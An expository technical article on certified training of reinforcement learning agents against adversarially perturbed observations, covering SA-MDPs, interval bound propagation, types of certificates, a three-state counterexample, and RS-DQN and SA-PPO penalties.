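# Certified training of reinforcement learning policies against perturbed observations

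## Perturbed observations and what a certificate says

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. When a neural network makes the decisions, a very small change in its input can change the action it outputs and lead the agent into a situation it would otherwise have avoided. Sensor noise or an attacker can cause such a change. Certified training methods aim to limit the damage with proofs. During training, an algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input within a stated distance of the real one. The training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) increases when those bounds allow a bad action.

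Researchers developed certified training for image classifiers and began applying it to reinforcement learning in about 2019. The weakness it addresses remains, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) starts from policies that perform well but lose much of their performance when the observed state changes by a small, bounded amount.

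### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot or the picture on the screen of a video game. The agent takes an action a_t and receives a numerical reward r_t. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns to each state either one action or a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|s). The return is the sum of γ^t·r_t over the episode, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, although experiments mostly report the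 undiscounted total reward of a test episode.

Two kinds of training are common in this field. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which handles tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game. The network takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value Q(s,a) for each action, which estimates the expected return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, by reducing the squared difference between the two. The trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A perturbed observation therefore changes the agent's action only if it gives another action the highest Q-value, and most certificates for DQN agents are proofs that this cannot happen.

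A robot that sets torques on its joints must choose from a continuous range of actions. Policy-gradient methods handle this by adjusting the policy network directly, so that actions that turned out better than average become more probable. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than average, where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common of these methods here, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that no single update gains by moving the policy far. The network usually outputs a mean μ(s), and the agent samples its action from a Gaussian around that mean. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020)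 uses a spread that does not depend on the state, so a false observation can change the distribution's mean but not its spread.

### The threat

So far the policy has received the true state s. Now suppose it receives a different state, ŝ. The environment still moves on from s, but under an action chosen for ŝ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from slightly wrong GPS coordinates and drives into a wall.

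The error must be limited, since an adversary who could show the agent anything would make the problem trivial. The perturbation set B(s) contains all observations that the adversary may show when the true state is s. In most of this literature it is a box, so each coordinate of the observation may differ from the truth by at most ε, the perturbation budget (‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε). The adversary may use the full budget at every step. For Atari games, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common choice is ε = 1/255, one level of brightness in an 8-bit image. A single ε fits images well because all pixels share a scale. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it fits robots less well, because positions, angles and torques have different units and measurement errors. They give each coordinate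 its own limit, which may be zero for a quantity that the agent knows exactly. Zhang and colleagues keep one ε for their simulated robots and apply it to normalized values.

Real sensor error is seldom malicious, but a guarantee against the worst error within the adversary's budget also covers every milder one, whatever its distribution. The partially observable MDP, the standard model for imperfect sensing, instead assigns fixed probabilities to observations given the state. An adversary that picks the most harmful observation doesn't follow fixed probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues defined a separate model, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an adversary can alter every observation before the agent receives it.

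Reinforcement learning can also fail in ways that a proof about observations does not cover. If friction or a robot's mass changes, the agent reads the state correctly but its actions have different effects; the robust MDP, an older model, handles this case. An attacker can also alter an action on its way to the motors, so that the robot does not carry out the policy's good choice. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with data or rewards during training, whereas here the policy is already trained and its weights are fixed. The survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classifies attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model. These categories are not always distinct in practice. Everett and colleagues mention an experiment in which a second agent could physically push its opponent but unexpectedly learned to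 distract it visually instead.

The first attacks of this kind on finished policies date from 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. They then attacked the agents with the fast gradient sign method, which comes from image classification and takes little compute. It computes how a loss responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The policy's own preferred action serves as the label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct action. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the change disappears when the image is stored in 8 bits. DQN agents tended to suffer most. The attack often still worked when Huang and colleagues computed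 it on a separately trained policy, even one trained with a different algorithm, though it did less harm. Another early study, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), also found that very small perturbations easily fool such policies.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a starker result with a stronger attack, which takes ten gradient steps instead of one. With ε = 1/255, the attack reduced an ordinary DQN agent's Pong score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum.

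These scores are of three kinds, which are easy to confuse. The clean return is the total reward without perturbation. The attacked return is the total reward under one particular attack. The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any allowed sequence of perturbations can cause. An attack gives only an upper bound on it, because a stronger attack might lower the return further. Training the attacker by reinforcement learning narrows the gap between the attacked and worst-case returns but does not prove how low the return can go. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from image classification. A 200-step gradient attack from ten random starting points failed to make the classifier mislabel a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same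 size limit that made it label the image a two.

### Bounding what a network can output

Bound propagation covers all allowed inputs at once instead of searching for a bad one. It computes, layer by layer, limits that the values in the network cannot exceed. The form that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one interval for every neuron. At a linear layer, IBP passes the centers of the intervals through like an ordinary input and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), it applies the function to each end of the interval. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

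A network with one input, one hidden neuron and two actions is enough to see how this works. Let

h = ReLU(2x − 1), Q₁ = 3h, Q₂ = h + 1.

At x = 1 the hidden neuron has the value h = 1, so Q₁ = 3 and Q₂ = 2, and the agent takes action 1. The observation may be off by up to ε. With ε = 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight of 2 doubles the half-width of this interval to 0.2, so h lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The output layer then gives the intervals in the first row of this table.

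| ε | h | Q₁ | Q₂ | True gap Q₁ − Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.8, 1.2] | [2.4, 3.6] | [1.8, 2.2] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| 0.2 | [0.6, 1.4] | [1.8, 4.2] | [1.6, 2.4] | [0.2, 1.8] |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible Q₁ is 2.4 and the highest possible Q₂ is 2.2, which proves that no allowed perturbation can change the action. At ε = 0.2, the intervals for Q₁ and Q₂ overlap between 1.8 and 2.4, so the calculation no longer proves this. The action still cannot change, since Q₁ − Q₂ = 3h − (h + 1) = 2h − 1, which is at least 0.2 because h is at least 0.6.

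Each interval contains every value its neuron can take, so the bounds never certify an unsafe action, though they may fail to certify a safe one. They are loose because Q₁ and Q₂ are bounded separately, even though both depend on the same hidden neuron h. Q₁ = 1.8 requires h = 0.6 and Q₂ = 2.4 requires h = 1.4, so the two values cannot occur together. Comparing the two intervals certifies the action only up to ε = 0.125, while the true limit is 0.25, where the outputs tie.

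In this small case, subtracting the outputs before bounding them fixes the problem completely. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the final linear layer with the comparison between outputs, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the aim of IBP as safe lower bounds on the differences between outputs. However, this fix applies only to the last layer. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but at x = 1 and ε = 0.2, IBP bounds each neuron between 0.8 and 1.2 and the difference between −0.4 and 0.4. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

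Tighter bounds take more computation. Finding exact bounds for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Everett and colleagues consider it infeasible for many robots that must decide in real time. Convex relaxations fall between IBP and exact bounds. They enclose each activation function between simple curves or straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. Zhang and colleagues combined IBP with a tighter relaxation, citing reports that training on IBP alone was unstable and hard to reproduce. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses plain IBP for its speed.

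IBP depends on training to be usable, as the small network shows. Replacing h = ReLU(2x − 1) with h = ReLU(x) leaves h at 1 and the Q-values at 3 and 2 when x = 1, but the hidden neuron now responds half as strongly to its input. At ε = 0.2, the separate intervals are [2.4, 3.6] and [1.8, 2.2], narrow enough for a certificate. A loss that contains the bounds rewards this kind of change, but the change can also make the policy worse at other inputs. At x = 0.7, the original network prefers action 2 (1.4 against 1.2), while the modified one prefers action 1 (2.1 against 1.7). If action 2 was the right choice there, the change that allowed a certificate at x = 1 also introduced a mistake at x = 0.7.

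Gowal and colleagues built their loss from two parts, the ordinary classification error and the error on the worst outputs that the intervals allow. They began training with all the weight on the first part and ε = 0, then gradually raised both ε and the weight of the second part. The method did not work well without the slow rise in ε. On a toy network, the intervals were very loose at first and tightened during training. For larger networks, they compared IBP with a solver that needs far more computation but is exact when it finishes in time. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, IBP could not rule out a wrong answer for 8.21% of test images, compared with 8.05% for the solver. The gap was larger on small color photographs at ε = 2/255, at 55.88% against 49.98%. These results are for networks trained with IBP, and an ordinarily trained network can be robust even when its intervals are too loose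 to prove it.

### What the guarantee is about

A classifier gives one answer, so there is little doubt about what to certify. An agent acts hundreds or thousands of times, and the literature contains separate guarantees for a single action, a value estimate and the return of an episode, which are not interchangeable.

The most common type of certificate, the per-step certificate, guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the action at one given state. The worked example has such a certificate at ε = 0.1. The action certification rate is the share of steps in test episodes that have one. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of zero for their ordinary DQN agents on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. The certified radius is the largest perturbation at which the action provably stays the same. With continuous actions, a perturbation nearly always changes the output slightly, so a per-step certificate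 can only limit the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound, U_s, on how far any observation in B(s) can move the action.

A certificate on a value estimate is a lower bound on the Q-value that the network can output for an action across all the states the agent might really be in. Everett and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs this more than classification does. It may be enough to tell a classifier's user that an answer is sensitive, but an agent has to act at every step, and knowing that an action is not certified doesn't tell it what to do. Lower bounds let it compare the available actions. However, they bound only the network's estimate, so if the network still overestimates an action's value after training, a valid bound can also be too high.

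Users mostly want a lower bound on the return of the whole episode. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define this as a number that the total reward cannot fall below when the adversary perturbs every observation within the budget. It is much harder to get than a per-step certificate. If every step of an episode is certified, the agent takes the same actions as before and the return is unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues note for agents that reach a rate of 100% on Pong. One uncertified step breaks the argument, because a different action leads to states that the clean episode never visited. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, a brute-force check must follow up to mⁿ trajectories (Zhang and colleagues print this as n^m), which is 59,049 for ten steps with three actions. A limit on how far a continuous action can move does not help much unless one can also work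 out how the environment responds to the altered action. Some methods avoid the enumeration by adding random noise to the observations and bounding the expected return statistically.

Certificates on returns differ in how they define the adversary's budget. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives the adversary one budget for the entire episode, while most work renews it at each step. If the budget is measured in the Euclidean norm, an adversary who spreads a total of ε evenly over 100 steps has only ε/10 for each. The same ε can therefore describe a much weaker adversary in one paper than in another.

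All of these certificates cover only the states for which they were computed. Zhang and colleagues point out that even when the certification rate on Pong is 100%, the proof holds only for the starting conditions in the test, and the game starts at random. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" because training with bounds certifies nothing about unchecked data. An agent can compute a new certificate at each step while it runs, even though it has only the perturbed observation ŝ. If ŝ is within ε of the true state, the true state is within ε of ŝ, so a proof that covers the whole box around ŝ also covers the true state.

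Even then, the proof establishes only that the policy would have taken the same action on a correct reading, not that the action is good. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which makes it certifiably robust everywhere but inaccurate. Similarly, a policy that always takes the same action would have a perfect action certification rate.

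## Does an optimal robust policy exist? A three-state example

An adversary cannot mislead a policy that ignores its observations, but such a policy usually gets a low return. The natural target for training is the policy with the highest worst-case return, if one exists. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic, memoryless policy with the highest expected return from every state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this guarantee can fail once an adversary chooses the observations. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, so it can be worked through by hand.

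### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Zhang and colleagues define the SA-MDP as a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), which adds perturbation sets B(s) to an ordinary MDP with states S and actions A. R(s,a,s′) is the reward, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. An adversary is a function ν that maps each state s to one observation ν(s) in B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)). The adversary knows the true state and the policy, but it must choose the observation before the agent draws its action.

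For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the expected discounted return from s against the worst adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. The adversary picks the ŝ that minimizes the immediate reward plus the discounted future rewards.

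One can solve the equation by guessing a value for every state, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the results as the next guess. This works because the calculation is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. For a given ŝ, the right-hand side averages both guesses with the same weights and multiplies them by γ, so the two results differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over ŝ preserves this bound, because if every number in one list is within γd of its counterpart in another, the smallest numbers in the two lists are also within γd of each other. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

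Finding the worst adversary is thus no harder in principle than solving an ordinary MDP. The adversary knows the true state and can choose the most harmful observation for each state. The agent, however, must respond to an observation ŝ in the same way in every true state where the adversary can show ŝ, and an action that helps in one of those states may hurt in another.

### Three states, two actions

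The states are S1, S2 and S3. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves one step round the cycle S1 → S2 → S3 → S1. The agent earns 1 for moving when it is in S1 and for staying when it is in S2 or S3. Anything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and B(s) always contains all three states, so the adversary can show any state at any time. (The transition list in the paper's appendix has some slips. These rules reproduce the values that the appendix reports.)

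Without an adversary, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its return from any state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can reduce this to zero. In S1 it shows the agent S2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In S2 and S3 it shows S1, so the agent moves and again earns nothing.

A deterministic policy assigns either staying or moving to each of the three observations, so there are eight possible policies. Six of them stay on at least one observation and move on at least one other. Against these, the adversary can force either action at every step, so they earn 0 from every state. The remaining two ignore the observation. Always staying earns 100 from S2 and S3 but 0 from S1, where the agent stays forever without reward. Always moving earns 1 each time the agent leaves S1, which happens once every three steps. Starting in S1, this comes to 1/(1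 − 0.99³), or about 33.67. The first reward arrives one step later from S3 and two steps later from S2, which gives 33.33 and 33.00.

A policy that flips a fair coin at every step also ignores the observation. In each state, one of the two actions gives a reward, and the policy chooses it half the time, so its expected return is 50 from every state, with or without the adversary.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
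|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

No deterministic policy does as well as the coin-flip policy from every state. Always staying is better from S2 and S3 but earns nothing from S1, and the other seven deterministic policies earn less than 50 from every state. This could not happen in an ordinary MDP, where every random policy has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as good in all states. Randomness helps here because the adversary can exploit any difference in how a policy acts on different observations, and the coin-flip policy uses the same probabilities on all of them.

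Some random policies do better than the fair coin. The adversary could show S1 at every step, so a policy can never guarantee more than it would earn by always acting as it does on S1. The agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring its observations, and it only has to choose the probability p of staying. The last two rows of the table, which also follow from the Bellman equation, give the returns for two values of p. At p = 0.9 the agent does better than with the fair coin from all three states. Raising p to 0.99 increases the returns from S2 and S3, where staying is the better action, but lowers the return from S1, which the agent now takes 100 steps on average to leave. The return from S1 peaks at about p = 0.9, while the returns from S2 and S3 are highest at p = 1.

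This conflict rules out a best policy. Such a policy would have to match always staying from S2 and S3, which means earning a reward at every step. It would have to stay with certainty on every observation, since the adversary can show any of them. But then it would earn 0 from S1, where the coin earns 50. So no memoryless policy, deterministic or random, is best in all three states. (A memoryless policy is one whose action depends only on the current observation; the formal term is stationary and Markovian.)

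### What the negative result depends on

The proof uses a demanding standard, under which one policy must have the highest worst-case return from every state. A designer who knows how often episodes begin in each state can instead maximize the average worst-case return, weighted by those frequencies. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem with several agents and proves that a policy with the highest average always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. This is because the average changes continuously with the policy's action probabilities, and a continuous function of probabilities always reaches a maximum. In the three-state example, if every episode starts in S1, the best memoryless policy stays about 90% of the time. If all three starting states are equally likely, the best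 one always stays, and it averages 66.7 even though a third of its episodes earn nothing.

Zhang and colleagues considered only memoryless policies and suggested that a policy with memory might do better. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that in the three-state example, no policy with memory is best from every state either. The reason is easiest to see when the agent does not learn its rewards as it acts. An adversary that always shows S1 then gives the agent the same history whether it started in S1 or S2, so memory cannot help it leave S1 but stay in S2. Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that for any distribution of starting states, there is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the agent nor the adversary gains by changing only its own strategy.

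Even when an optimal robust policy exists, it may be hard to find. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that computing an optimal defense is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof works even if B(s) contains just one observation for each state. The adversary then has no choice, but several states may share an observation, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP, for which finding the best memoryless policy is already NP-hard.

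In practice, the size of B(s) probably matters more than memory or the choice of standard. In the example, the adversary can make any state look like any other, which is a much larger perturbation than a brightness change of 1/255. Suppose instead that it can only make S1 and S2 look like each other, so the agent always recognizes S3. A policy that moves on S1 and S2 and stays on S3 then has worst-case returns of 99.01, 99 and 100. There is still no best policy, since staying on S1 and S2 as well would raise the return from S2 to 100 but cut the return from S1 to 0. But the compromise now loses at most one point. If the adversary can only confuse S2 with S3, the conflict disappears, and the ordinary optimum has a return of 100 from every state under any attack. Zhang and colleagues also bound the possible loss in general, based on how much a perturbation can change the action probabilities.

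### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

Confusing S2 with S3 does no harm because staying is the best action in both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that nearly all small perturbations are harmless in the same way. Let Q* be the Q-function of the ordinary optimal policy. They define B*(s) as the set of observations in B(s) that have the same best action as s under Q*, or the same set of best actions if there is a tie. In the three-state example, B*(S1) contains only S1, while B*(S2) and B*(S3) both contain S2 and S3.

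In 2024 they assumed that B*(s) equals B(s) for every state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced this assumption with a new model, the intrinsic SA-MDP, in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. In this model, the adversary may show only observations from B*(s), and they proved that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy from every state.

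An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* still takes an optimal action for s, whatever the adversary shows it, so it achieves the optimal return of the ordinary MDP from s. No policy can do better under attack, because a policy combined with an adversary is itself a policy in the ordinary MDP.

If this model fits real tasks, a policy can be robust without losing any clean return, and agents are fragile because they learn Q* imperfectly. Li and colleagues support this with a constructed task in which a Q-function can be very accurate on average and still have a harmful observation within ε of almost every state. But the theorem follows almost directly from the restriction on the adversary, so its practical value depends on how often real perturbations violate that restriction.

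### How many states the restriction leaves out

A state is exposed if some observation within ε of it has a different best action. Li and colleagues prove that every exposed state lies within ε of a tie, where two or more actions are equally good, or of a jump in Q*. Suppose braking is best in one state and turning is best in another. If Q* changes continuously along the straight line between them, there must be a tie somewhere on that line.

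They then estimate that in complicated tasks the exposed states have a volume of about ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that would be one part in ten billion. But the proof, in the appendix of the 2025 paper, requires Q* to be continuous and the number of ties to be finite. In a square, or a box with more dimensions, a finite number of points cannot separate one region from another, so any two other states are connected by a path that avoids every tie. Since Q* is continuous, the best action can change only at a tie, so the same action must be best in all of these states. With two or more dimensions, the estimate therefore covers only tasks that an agent can solve by always taking the same action.

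When the best action does vary, the ties usually form a boundary, such as a curve in a square or a surface in a cube. The exposed states form a band around it about 2ε wide. If a straight boundary divides a square of side 1 down the middle, the band covers 10% of the area at ε = 0.05, whereas ε^d gives 0.25%. Adding dimensions does not shrink this share, so the band also takes up 10% of the volume of a ten-dimensional box with sides of length 1 and the same kind of boundary. Jumps in Q* have the same effect. Li and colleagues point out that the jumps themselves usually have zero volume, but the band of states around a jump has positive volume.

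Volume is a poor measure of the danger because agents visit some states more often than others. For example, a controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right keeps the pole near the angle where the best push changes direction, so it may spend much of its time in the band.

The argument still partly holds when the band is large, because the loss can be small. Near a tie, the second-best action is almost as good as the best. If no action's Q* changes by more than L per unit of distance, an agent that acts on an observation within ε of the true state loses at most 2Lε through its choice at that step, and at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) in total. The ordinary optimum is therefore nearly robust where Q* is smooth, even though many states are exposed. This reasoning fails where Q* jumps, because a tiny error in position can make the agent choose a disastrous action instead of a good one.

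Obstacles create such jumps. A car close to a pillar should steer left if it is slightly left of the center and right if it is slightly right, so a small GPS error can reverse the choice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrate the problem in a small grid with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1. They computed the optimal policy exactly and stored it in a table, so neural network errors played no part. Without an adversary, the agent reached the target. When the adversary could shift the observed position by one cell, it repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. One cell is a large error on a small grid, but the failure comes from the ordinary optimal policy, so learning Q* more accurately would not prevent it. The intrinsic SA-MDP would rule out the harmful shifts, but a real position sensor could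 still produce them.

The assumption is much more plausible for Atari games. Li and colleagues show attacked frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the ball, cars or trucks are in the same place as in the original frames, so the best action has not changed. Moving the ball by one pixel would change some brightness values by far more than 1/255, so two real frames that require different actions are unlikely to be within the perturbation budget of each other.

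The theorem fits robots less well because it assumes a finite set of actions. The best torque for a joint usually changes a little with every change in its angle, so B*(s), taken literally, would contain little besides s itself. For a robot, the important quantity is how much reward it loses by taking a slightly wrong action.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap between this theory and training. The researchers, several of whom also worked on the intrinsic SA-MDP, trained simulated robots in the ordinary way and against the strongest adversary they could produce. Adversarial training lowered the clean return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the clean return fell from 5,048 to 1,412, while the lowest return under six attacks rose from −213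 to 1,079.

They argue that the two kinds of training share the same best policy, but that a strong adversary makes training more likely to get stuck at a worse policy that no small change improves. A two-state example supports this. The example is an intrinsic SA-MDP, so the ordinary and robust optima coincide, yet adversarial training can stop at a policy with less than half the clean return of the ordinary one, measured from the lowest possible return. The robot results are harder to interpret, because clean returns would also fall if the best robust policy for these tasks differed from the ordinary optimum.

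## SA-DQN and SA-PPO: penalizing changes of action

Even if no policy is best from every state, training can make a policy's actions less sensitive to small errors in its observations. Certified training of image classifiers penalizes the wrong answers that the bounds still allow, so it needs a correct label for every image. A reinforcement learning agent has no labels, because nobody knows the best action in advance. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) solved this problem by using one network to produce the labels for another.

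### Labels from a second network

Their method, Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), trains a Q-network in the usual way. Alongside it, a student network of the same design learns to pick the action the Q-network ranks highest. The student plays the game during and after training, and the Q-network learns from the experience the student collects. The student's task is ordinary classification, with the game frame as the input and the Q-network's choice on the unperturbed frame as the label, so researchers can train it with any defense developed for classifiers.

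Fischer and colleagues separated the student from the Q-network because earlier attempts to train a Q-network directly on attacked inputs had badly hurt its scores. Since a Q-network's training targets depend on its own predictions, a constraint that distorts the predictions also distorts the targets. In RS-DQN, the robustness loss acts only on the student. It can still affect the Q-network indirectly, since a student that plays badly collects less useful experience.

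In the certified version, IBP bounds the student's outputs over all frames within ε of the real one. The loss combines the ordinary classification error with an error computed from these bounds. Over 4 million frames of training, the weight gradually shifts to the second error while ε rises from 0 to 1/255. Fischer and colleagues tested the trained agents on five Atari games. The table gives averages over 15 episodes and expresses the certified radius in brightness levels of an 8-bit image.

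| Game | DQN score | Certified RS-DQN score | Certified radius of RS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

The ordinary DQN agents had certified radii of at most 0.001 levels, so the gain in provable robustness is large. Fischer and colleagues call the scores slightly lower than those of DQN, which is fair for Freeway and Boxing, but the agent lost 15 points on Pong and 45% of its score on RoadRunner. The radii are also averages, so a mean of 1.08 on Pong doesn't rule out many frames on which a change of one brightness level could alter the action.

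### From changed actions to lost return

RS-DQN treats actions as class labels, so it is unclear how to extend it to robots, whose actions are continuous. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues took a more general approach. They asked how much return an agent can lose if a perturbation changes its action probabilities by a limited amount, then trained agents to keep that change small.

The total variation distance D_TV measures the change in action probabilities. It is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences in probability, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a car brakes with probability 0.7 and turns with probability 0.3, and a false reading changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

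Let V(s) be the expected return from s without an adversary and Ṽ(s) the expected return against the worst adversary. Theorem 5 of their paper states that for every state s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max over s′ of max over ŝ in B(s′) of D_TV(π(·|s′), π(·|ŝ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|, and max|R| is the largest absolute reward.

The proof treats the policy and its adversary as a single policy in the ordinary MDP and applies an existing bound on the difference in return between two policies. The agent loses return because it takes worse actions more often in the states it would have visited anyway, and because those actions lead it to other states, where it may receive less reward from then on. The second loss accounts for the factor 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, so a deviation can begin at any of about 100 steps and reduce the reward for about another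 100.

Andam and colleagues found a small error in the constant. The term for worse actions in familiar states lacks a factor of 1/(1−γ), and the correct value is α = 2·max|R|/(1−γ)². The correction makes little difference when γ is close to 1. For example, with γ = 0.99 and max|R| = 1, it raises α from 19,802 to 20,000.

Either value makes the guarantee very weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Once the largest total variation distance exceeds about 0.005, the bound on the loss exceeds 100 and is uninformative. In the car example, a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 1,980. For a DQN agent, which always takes its top-ranked action, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The theorem therefore guarantees the full return if no perturbation changes the action in any state, and guarantees nothing otherwise.

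Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Suppose the distance is at most δ in every state. One can pair each clean episode with an attacked one so that, as long as they have not yet separated, they take the same action with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. The agent loses nothing until the two episodes separate and at most 1 per step afterwards. Adding up the discounted losses gives a bound of

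δ / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γδ)].

At δ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this limits the loss to 33, whereas Theorem 5 allows 99. But at δ = 0.1, the tighter bound still allows a loss of 92. No general bound can improve on it, because in a task where one wrong action ends all future reward, an otherwise optimal agent that errs with probability δ at each step loses exactly this amount. A stronger guarantee requires information about the environment.

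The theorem also takes a maximum over all states, including those the agent never reaches. Training cannot check them all, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum over the states in the collected episodes. A large change of action in an unvisited state would therefore greatly loosen the theorem's bound without affecting the training loss. Andam and colleagues narrowed this gap between the theorem and training by proving a version that uses the average over the states the unperturbed policy visits, though training still estimates that average from a limited sample.

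Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, applied the theorem, with the uncorrected constant, to networks after removing some of their weights. They bounded the change in the policy by a product of the sizes of the layers' weights. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase that product, so pruning never worsens the bound. Pruning can still make the network itself more sensitive, for instance by removing one of two neurons that had canceled each other out. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose. In their experiments, moderate pruning often improved robustness on three simulated robots without much loss of clean return.

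### Three penalties

Zhang and colleagues turned the theorem into a penalty for three learning algorithms and gave the new versions the prefix SA, for state-adversarial. Each new version adds κ times the penalty to the algorithm's ordinary loss, where κ sets the balance between performance and robustness.

For PPO, they replaced the total variation distance, which is hard to compute for most distributions, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Reducing the KL divergence also limits the total variation distance, because D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). For Gaussian policies whose spread does not depend on the state, the formula is simple. With a single action of standard deviation σ, the penalty at state s is

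max over ŝ in B(s) of ½ · [(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ]².

If σ is 0.5 and a perturbation can shift one joint's mean torque by 0.1, the penalty is 0.02. Doubling the shift quadruples the penalty, so the states where the action can change most have the most influence on this part of training. With several joints, the penalty depends on the sum of their squared shifts.

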